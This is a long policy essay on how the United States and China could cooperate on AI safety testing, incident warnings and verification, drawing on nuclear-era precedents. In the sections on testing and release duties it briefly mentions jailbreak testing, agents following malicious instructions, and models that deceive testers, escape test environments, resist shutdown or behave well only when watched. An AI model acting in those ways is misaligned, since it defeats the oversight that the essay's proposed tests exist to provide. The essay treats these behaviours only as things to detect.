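Every later step carries some risk of helping a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides this risk into four parts. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival more than one's own side. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it could give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

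They then assessed four areas of work against these risks, drawing on history, basic game theory and existing proposals. They judged two areas easier for rivals. These are research on verification, meaning technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, and protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly record what both sides already know. They judged the other two harder, though they did not advise rivals to avoid them. Shared infrastructure is harder because computing power bought for safety research can also be used to train weapons software. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are harder because testers may have to reveal secrets about the danger they are testing for.

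These are reasoned judgements without measurements behind them, and they cover risks but not benefits. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and a team in Beijing might well worry more about inspectors and less about leaked techniques. The ranking also covers only research on verification, which two universities can do with public models. Using the results inside a rival's data centre is far more sensitive, so it comes last in the table above.

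Critics of cooperation mainly object that safety methods also spread capability, and they have good evidence. Developers began training models on human ratings of their answers partly for safety, but the technique also made the models more useful. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers look for ways to draw out its full abilities. One early method was telling the model to "think step by step", which companies later built into their products. Developers can also use a good test of a dangerous skill to see whether a model is getting better at it.

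Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations would accept a narrow safety dialogue only alongside tighter export controls. According to Domino Theory, the worry is that Beijing will use the talks to extract concessions that help it close the AI gap. Anthropic also supports tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models catch up, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release products faster and test them less.

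One reply is that safer Chinese models protect Americans too. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download, account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A commentary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo adds that exchanges on testing need no deep trust, because each country wants to keep control of its own systems whatever the other does. Bucknall and colleagues recount a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

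That last condition is the useful test for AI, and a method passes if an engineer can explain it without revealing how to make a model stronger or build a weapon. A glossary and a form for recording test results pass easily, but the deputies should leave out techniques for drawing out a model's best hacking performance because they fail this test.

### Exchanging published testing methods

In his November speech, Bessent said he aimed to exchange practices for testing models before release. This was a change of tone from May, when he told CNBC that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. A Chinese official who remembers the May remark may expect to be lectured. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has used friendlier language. According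 to AI Safety in China, he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety in which both sides "check brakes before setting off".

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also recommends starting with how to test for extreme risks. It compares such tests to car crash tests, but notes that AI tests are immature and mostly lack common standards. It also notes that a model, unlike a car, changes after release as its developer updates it and users find new abilities.

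In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Version 3.0 of the AI safety framework published by China's standards committee lists models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training (The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*). The two sides could compare how they would detect a model that behaves well only because it is being tested.

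The counterparts should exchange the design of tests but not the questions. Once questions circulate, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which makes the scores unreliable. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) recently worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test called DualChem, which has 600 questions on work that could produce either useful or harmful substances. Scale ran it on about 30 models and found that even those that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An American official could describe that result to a Chinese colleague without sharing the questions.

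Finding the right people may be harder than finding safe material. Asia Society observes that the bodies in both countries that know most about testing often lack authority, while those with authority can't test advanced models. Lee and Hedlin also find that China has no specialised central body like CAISI. That is another reason to pair testers with officials who can tell companies to change what they do.

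### Testing the same public model

In a parallel test, each side tests the same model separately, and they then compare results. The safety institutes' network has done this three times. In its November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They checked its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up facts that were not in a text it was given.

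The second exercise, in early 2025, tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The testers also used other AI models to grade the answers, but found that people still had to check the grades.

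In the third exercise, published in July 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Settings that seem minor, such as how many attempts an agent gets, affected the scores. The institutes learned more about testing than about the models in all three exercises. That is a good reason for rivals to run similar ones, because two governments that disagree about a model's danger should first find out whether they are measuring it the same way.

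The AI Security Institute lists ten members of the network, now known as NAAIMES: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. No Chinese institution is known to have joined any of the three exercises, even though one included Mandarin and Cantonese. Contact has been indirect. Chinese experts contributed to the international scientific report on AI safety, and Tsinghua University scholars helped plan a 2025 Singapore conference that drew up shared research priorities. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

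Americans already test Chinese models without asking permission, because many are free to download. In 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that an outside evaluation found another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with bioweapons. These findings may be right, but Chinese developers have an excuse to ignore them when American officials use them to promote American models.

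A joint US-China testing exercise could use one open model from each country and a harmless subject, such as whether an agent obeys an order to stop. Each side would write down its method before starting. The teams can trace any disagreement to their settings or grading if they use the same questions. If each team instead keeps its own 600 questions secret and the model gets about half right, chance alone could easily put the two scores five points apart, so a small gap would not show that the teams' methods differ.

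A neutral host could make secret test questions easier to use. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, runs a programme in which one party supplies a dataset and another supplies a model. NIST then reports the scores without letting anyone train on the data. Beijing would not trust NIST with this, but Singapore has run such exercises and has good relations with both Beijing and Washington.

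This step depends on companies continuing to publish their models. In July, MacCarthy reported that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open releases, and that China would then probably close itself off rather than share what had happened. That is a reason to run the first parallel test soon.

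### What developers must do before release

Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This would go beyond comparing tests, and officials would have to settle which models the duty covers, who runs the tests, what result should stop a release, and when an updated model needs retesting.

The Trump administration has resisted binding duties on developers, but the US and Chinese governments both already intervene in model releases. MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing system in which US officials use export controls to decide which American models are available to everyone, which are limited to approved users and which stay banned. In China, some services need a security assessment and a filing before launch. Officials there have also visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced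 models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

The two systems are hard to merge. China's binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and its framework on escaping or self-improving models is only guidance. Chinese regulators can inspect training data, but no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model through training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators that right at American laboratories, but US law doesn't grant it either.

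A modest common standard could therefore specify what a developer should have done and leave open who must enforce it. Before releasing a model above an agreed level of ability, the developer would test whether it can help with weapons, whether it can hack and whether it resists being shut down, and would keep the results. Each government could turn this into a law, a condition of an export licence or a request. American companies that already run such tests would lose little, while smaller developers in both countries would face new costs.

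Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own products. The Chinese broadcaster's article makes a similar complaint, that rules written mainly by Americans would not be widely accepted. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that California could act first while Washington is slow. There is some precedent, because California has signed climate agreements with Chinese authorities, but the state can't bind the federal government.

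### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The last step, checking whether the other side keeps a promise, has a nuclear precedent. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately.

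Both countries used seismic waves to estimate the size of each other's explosions. But the rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the administration had misread the signals. The Americans wanted to take measurements right next to the explosions, while the Soviets preferred seismic monitoring.

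At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods together. In January 1988, experts from each country visited the other's test site. In Moscow in May, the foreign ministers signed detailed rules for the experiment. Each country then sent several dozen specialists with their own equipment to live at the other's site for weeks.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The teams had lowered cables into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cables from the bottom up, and electrical pulses measured how fast they shortened. Specialists can calculate the explosion's yield, the energy it releases, from that speed. The teams did the same at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides also recorded the explosions on distant seismographs and exchanged data on earlier tests, so they could correct their seismic estimates.

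Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990. It gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. It also allowed the host to briefly block the cable signals at the moment of explosion, which could reveal something about the warhead's design. The treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol. The protocol removed the main objection to ratification, but relations were already improving fast, and the experiment alone would not have produced it.

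Several features carry over to AI. Each team brought its own instruments, both measured the same event, and both countries hosted, so neither had to accept the other's word. The rules protected design secrets but still let each side learn the one fact it needed. A parallel test of an open model could follow the same pattern at far lower cost.

The central measurement from 1988 does not carry over to AI. An explosion's yield is one number, but a model's score depends on the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow. A high score proves that a model can do something, but a low one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Both governments' experts also worry that models may behave differently when they are being watched, which an explosion can't do. Finally, the scientists of 1988 were checking a limit that leaders had agreed 14 years earlier,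 whereas Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any measurable limit for AI.

### Checking a promise about AI

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, thinks limits that slow AI development would be a mistake. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right about this for now, but some smaller promises are easier to check.

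| Promise | Possible check | What the check reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report serious incidents | Read the published rule | Nothing secret | Companies may ignore the rule |
| A developer tested this model before release | A dated digital fingerprint of the test report | Nothing, until someone opens the report | The tests may have been poor |
| A developer trained this model on the data it declared | A technical audit of the training records | A good deal about the model | The methods are still experimental |
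| No training run exceeds an agreed size | Chip counts, visits to data centres, meters in the hardware | Locations, equipment and security | Hidden data centres |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint. On the day it releases a model, a developer could publish the fingerprint of its report on the model and keep the report private. If the model later caused an incident abroad, the developer could show the report to both governments. They would recalculate the fingerprint and, if it matched the published one, know that nobody had changed the report since. The method is inexpensive and uses ordinary software, and the two governments could try it with one volunteer company each.

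Checking the size of training runs is much more intrusive. An inspector who counts chips will also see what kind they are and how the building is guarded. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which limited what observation flights could see by requiring certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A meter on a chip could in principle report the amount of computing without revealing anything about the model. If the two sides develop the meter together, one side might hide a flaw that lets it cheat, so the paper suggests publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults. Kimmel doubts that China would accept this kind of openness, because it may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise.

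Inspectors could check a random sample of declared training runs instead of all of them. If one in ten runs on a long list broke the agreed limit, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one violation (1 − 0.9²⁰). But runs at a secret data centre would not be on the list, and intelligence agencies would still have to find the site.

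## How such mechanisms fail, and how to tell whether one works

Joint tests, drills and inspections all need officials who keep dealing with each other when relations turn bad. Several earlier mechanisms broke down at that point. Governments deliberately cut some of them off, while others kept meeting but achieved little, or lost the people who had made them work.

### Suspension as a punishment

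On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei, China's foreign ministry announced it was cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending five areas of civilian cooperation. The first of these restarted after three months, and the last after more than two years.

| Channel | First visible return | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali | 3 months |
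| Defence policy talks | January 2024, in Washington | 17 months |
| Work against illegal drugs | January 2024, in Beijing | 18 months |
| Military talks on safety at sea | April 2024, in Hawaii | 20 months |
| Return of illegal migrants | June 2024, a charter flight to China | About 23 months |
| Calls between regional military commanders | September 2024, by video | 25 months |
| Legal help in criminal cases, and work against cross-border crime | Some contact during 2024, with no clear restart date | Unclear |

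The presidents were talking again after three months, so the long delays in reopening the military channels had little to do with a lack of contact between leaders. The shooting down of the Chinese balloon in February 2023 set back the reopening, but China also kept the channels shut because the Americans so plainly wanted them. The commanders whose ships and aircraft might collide waited longest for contact. American officials who publicly praise the AI incident channel may be giving Beijing a reason to cut it in the next dispute.

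Russia withdrew from New START's working arrangements in stages. Both countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and on 8 August 2022 Russia told Washington that it would not let American inspectors return. The treaty's consultative commission was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November, but Russia called off the session the day before and did not offer a new date. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and the commission did not meet again before the treaty expired.

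The early sign was therefore a session postponed with no new date, almost three months before the formal break. Russia kept sending notices of missile launches because they were covered by a separate agreement from 1988. Drafters can copy this by putting the duty to warn in its own short text, with its own staff, so that a government can leave the AI dialogue without shutting down the warning line. No text can make the other side answer, but a separate one at least removes the easiest excuse for not answering.

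### Long lists of outcomes

Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao created the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue in April 2009. It met once a year until 2016, led by the American secretaries of state and the treasury and two senior Chinese officials. Nearly 200 American officials flew to Beijing for the 2010 round. In 2015 the strategic half of the talks alone produced a list of more than 120 outcomes, many of which recorded only that the two sides had discussed a subject or would discuss it again.

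Critics thought Beijing was using the meetings to buy time. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative's office told Congress that years of high-level dialogues had failed to fundamentally change China's trade policies. By then Trump had replaced the Dialogue with four narrower ones. The economic dialogue met once, in July 2017, and ended without a joint statement, so a narrower format did not help much either.

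Defenders point to a working group on climate change that reported to the Dialogue from 2013. Its officials helped with the preparatory work for the emissions targets that Obama and Xi announced together in November 2014. A cyber working group started in the same year, but China suspended it in May 2014 over American charges against five Chinese military officers. The Dialogue seems to have been useful where a small group had a definite task and both leaders wanted the result. The long lists made it hard to see which items met those conditions.

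The AI dialogue already shows a mild form of the early sign, since its stated purpose is "to exchange views". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford's DigiChina after the May summit, described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that "the low-hanging fruit is this risk conversation". That is a reasonable aim for a first or second session but would be a poor result for a fourth. The counterparts could limit themselves to three tasks at a time, each with an owner and a date, and publish a list of unfinished tasks before adding new ones.

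### When the sponsors leave

At Woodside in November 2023, Xi agreed to restore high-level military contacts, but China had no defence minister at the time. General Li Shangfu had disappeared from public view in August and lost his post in October. His successor, Dong Jun, took over at the end of December and first spoke to US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in April 2024, five months after the presidents' agreement.

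The AI arrangement depends even more on individuals. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both men were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. He meant this as reassurance, but it covers only their time in office, and Trump leaves in January 2029. His party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and a hostile Congress could call hearings on any concession to China or refuse to fund a duty desk. In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option", so Beijing seems to be relying on one man as well.

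Turnover among officials below the leaders can do as much damage. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump has just replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages. A new director would need a briefing on the channel before helping with an incident.

An arrangement is in danger when only its founders can say what they agreed. This warning sign is already present, because Bessent and He still handle much of the contact themselves. Besides career deputies and matching records, the two governments need a handover meeting within 30 days of any change of officials, where the remaining officials brief the newcomer on the warnings already sent. A new president should also reaffirm the commitment early, although a reaffirmation achieves little without a schedule of meetings. Trump's first administration reaffirmed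 the 2015 cyber promise but then let the meetings stop.

### The chip rule of 16 November

American law already banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Thailand. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China must get American export licences within 90 days. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) adds that these data centres must also identify their users. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil need licences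 to receive advanced chips, but that the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

The stakes for China are large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The article also describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce. The US held off on new technology restrictions while China let critical minerals flow to American buyers. Each side now accuses the other of not fully keeping the bargain.

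Commerce, unusually, announced that the National Security Council and Bessent's own Treasury Department had written the rule. The AI dialogue is also formally tied to trade. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said the first session took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism".

The link did not wreck the summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese readout did not mention chips, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* points out. The officials' round may have suffered more. People briefed on the preparations had expected AI discussions around the summit, but neither government has confirmed a formal session.

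January will be a harder test. The tariff truce expires on the 10th, and the deadline for data centre licences follows in mid-February. China can also bargain with minerals, because its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire in late November. If the AI line is still unfinished when negotiators are bargaining over tariffs, licences and minerals, either side could hold it back and lose almost nothing.

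The clearest warning that the AI talks are being tied to trade disputes would be an official blaming a delay in them on chips, tariffs or magnets. Besides scheduling the deputies' meetings separately from trade talks, Washington could tell the Chinese deputy about a new chip rule a few hours before publishing it. The notice would show that the Americans intend to keep the two subjects apart, without giving Beijing a chance to bargain.

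### Statements that take the place of action

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim long-range nuclear missiles at each other. Clinton told Americans many times afterwards that no Russian missile was pointing at their children. As far as anyone knew this was true, but neither government could check the other's settings, crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and both countries kept large numbers of missiles ready to launch. The promise did no direct harm, but it let voters believe the danger was gone when it had barely changed.

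The statements after Shenzhen could have the same effect. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ found no details of what these guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump had also said both leaders want regulations. Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions. Neither government has published a text containing the guardrails, the regulations or the military rule.

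When a leader repeats the slogan about guardrails, a member of Congress may reasonably conclude that somebody is building them. That makes it seem less urgent to work out how an AI error could start a war, which Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council wants governments to do. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," Liao told VOA.

If public claims about the mechanism grow while its list of completed tasks stays the same, it is creating false comfort. Journalists and legislators can ask which office has changed what it does because of the promise. The two governments could also agree that when one announces a new commitment, the other will publish it in its own language within a week. If Beijing has not published the military rule by then, American officials should stop describing it as agreed.

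### The objections to talking at all

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be "close to the most that the current bilateral relationship can accommodate", in VOA's paraphrase. The Shenzhen meeting that followed supports his view so far, because it added large claims but no new text on AI.

McGuire's view is a better argument against a new declaration than against finishing the channel. The presidents have already approved a warning line, so staffing it requires no further political concession. He also thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. If the two governments can sustain only one AI agreement, officials should focus on making it work. He would look right if, after months of calm, the governments still could not agree on which incidents require a call.

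A second objection is that talks help a rival catch up. Part of the answer is that a developer learns very little from a warning with no model design in it. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials also argue that talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

That argument applies to both sides, since Chinese officials will also learn about American weaknesses. A more serious risk is that Washington might delay its controls to keep the talks cordial. Trump suggested that Commerce had held back restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat. On the day he left for Asia, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Yet his administration issued the chip rule that same day, and by early December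 it had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The talks have not stopped Washington from tightening controls. Critics would have a stronger case if Washington delayed signing a future rule because an AI session was coming up.

Other sceptics say that promises nobody can check bind only the honest side. David Sacks makes a similar complaint about trust and verification. The objection is right about any promise that puts the side keeping it at a disadvantage. An American laboratory that slowed down while a Chinese one secretly carried on would fall behind.

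It is much weaker against promises that each side would be wise to keep even if the other did not. The United States should want a person to check an AI warning of nuclear attack whether or not China does the same. The duty to warn falls somewhere in between, because a government can hide an incident but cannot be sure that it will stay hidden. If each concealed incident had a 40% chance of becoming public, a government that hid three would have about a one-in-five chance of keeping them all secret (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Once the other side found out, it could stop sending its own warnings, though this threat works only if it has been sending some.

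### Chinese doubts about American motives

Beijing has raised similar objections. The day after the chip rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and that the move "runs counter to the consensus", The Business Times reported. On 4 December he warned against a "technological iron curtain". George Chen of The Asia Group told Head Topics that Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment".

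The timing of American actions feeds this suspicion. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several that preceded the May summit: sanctions on three Chinese satellite imagery firms and several oil refineries, a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of stealing American AI, and charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent, which prosecutors unsealed 48 hours before Trump landed. American agencies may have acted separately, but their actions can easily look coordinated to Beijing.

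A Chinese official could also believe the former American officials who say the talks are valuable because they reveal China's vulnerabilities. He would then have good reason to send people who have nothing to reveal. American advocates of dialogue therefore undermine it a little each time they promote it at home as a source of intelligence.

No wording will remove these doubts, and some are justified, since Washington does want to keep its lead. But China can benefit from learning which addresses to block without trusting American motives. It can test the channel with little at stake by sending a minor notice of its own and watching what the Americans do with it. If an American agency leaked the notice or used it to justify a sanction, Beijing would know the channel could not be trusted. Before the first notice arrives, the American deputy should get a written order from the president forbidding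 such use.

### A scorecard

Statements and meetings are easy to count but are weak evidence of whether a warning would get through. The five signs below are harder to produce without real work. Each is worth one point, or half a point if only part of it is in place. The day count starts on 25 September 2026, when the White House published its text, and the results are as of 4 December, day 70.

| Due | Sign | What outsiders could see | Result on 4 December | Points |
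|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Named staff | Each government names its deputy and the office that answers the line | Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither government has named a deputy or a duty office | 0.5 |
| Day 90 | Agreed threshold | Both announce that they have agreed on which incidents require a warning, even if the text is private | No announcement | 0 |
| Day 365 | Completed drill | Both give the date of a drill and say whether a developer took part | None known | 0 |
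| Day 365 | First real notice | Both publish how many notices they exchanged, without the contents | None known, and the line was not working in mid-November | 0 |
| Day 365 | Meeting during a crisis | The officials meet on the planned date despite a serious dispute | The presidents met three days after the chip rule, but no officials' session is confirmed | 0 |

The arrangement scores half a point out of five, but only the first deadline has passed. The score is best read as showing that the two governments are late in naming staff and still have time for the rest. The 90-day mark falls on 24 December, soon after the G20 summit in Miami.

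Of these signs, a meeting during a crisis is the strongest evidence that the mechanism will last. It is also the only one the two governments cannot arrange in advance, so a year without a crisis would leave that row blank through no fault of theirs. Named staff are necessary but are weak evidence, since the defence officials who answered test calls for years later stopped answering.

A year without a single notice would be more worrying. The two-level threshold suggested earlier might produce about 20 notices and three warnings a year. If incidents happen independently, the chance of a year with no warnings would be about 5% (e⁻³), and a year with no notices either would be almost impossible. These estimates are rough, and if the average were one warning a year, the chance of none would rise to 37%. A year with neither notices nor warnings would still suggest that one of the governments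 was withholding information.

A channel that works could look ineffective because its use is secret. The two sides may already have exchanged telephone numbers, or even a warning, without telling anyone. Publishing a yearly count of warnings would solve most of this problem without revealing intelligence. Until then, whenever an American or Chinese AI system is publicly found to have broken into the other country's computers, reporters and legislators can ask both governments when the victim's side first heard about it. Australia waited 84 days to hear of an incident in 2026. If Beijing or Washington heard within two or three days, that would suggest the channel works.
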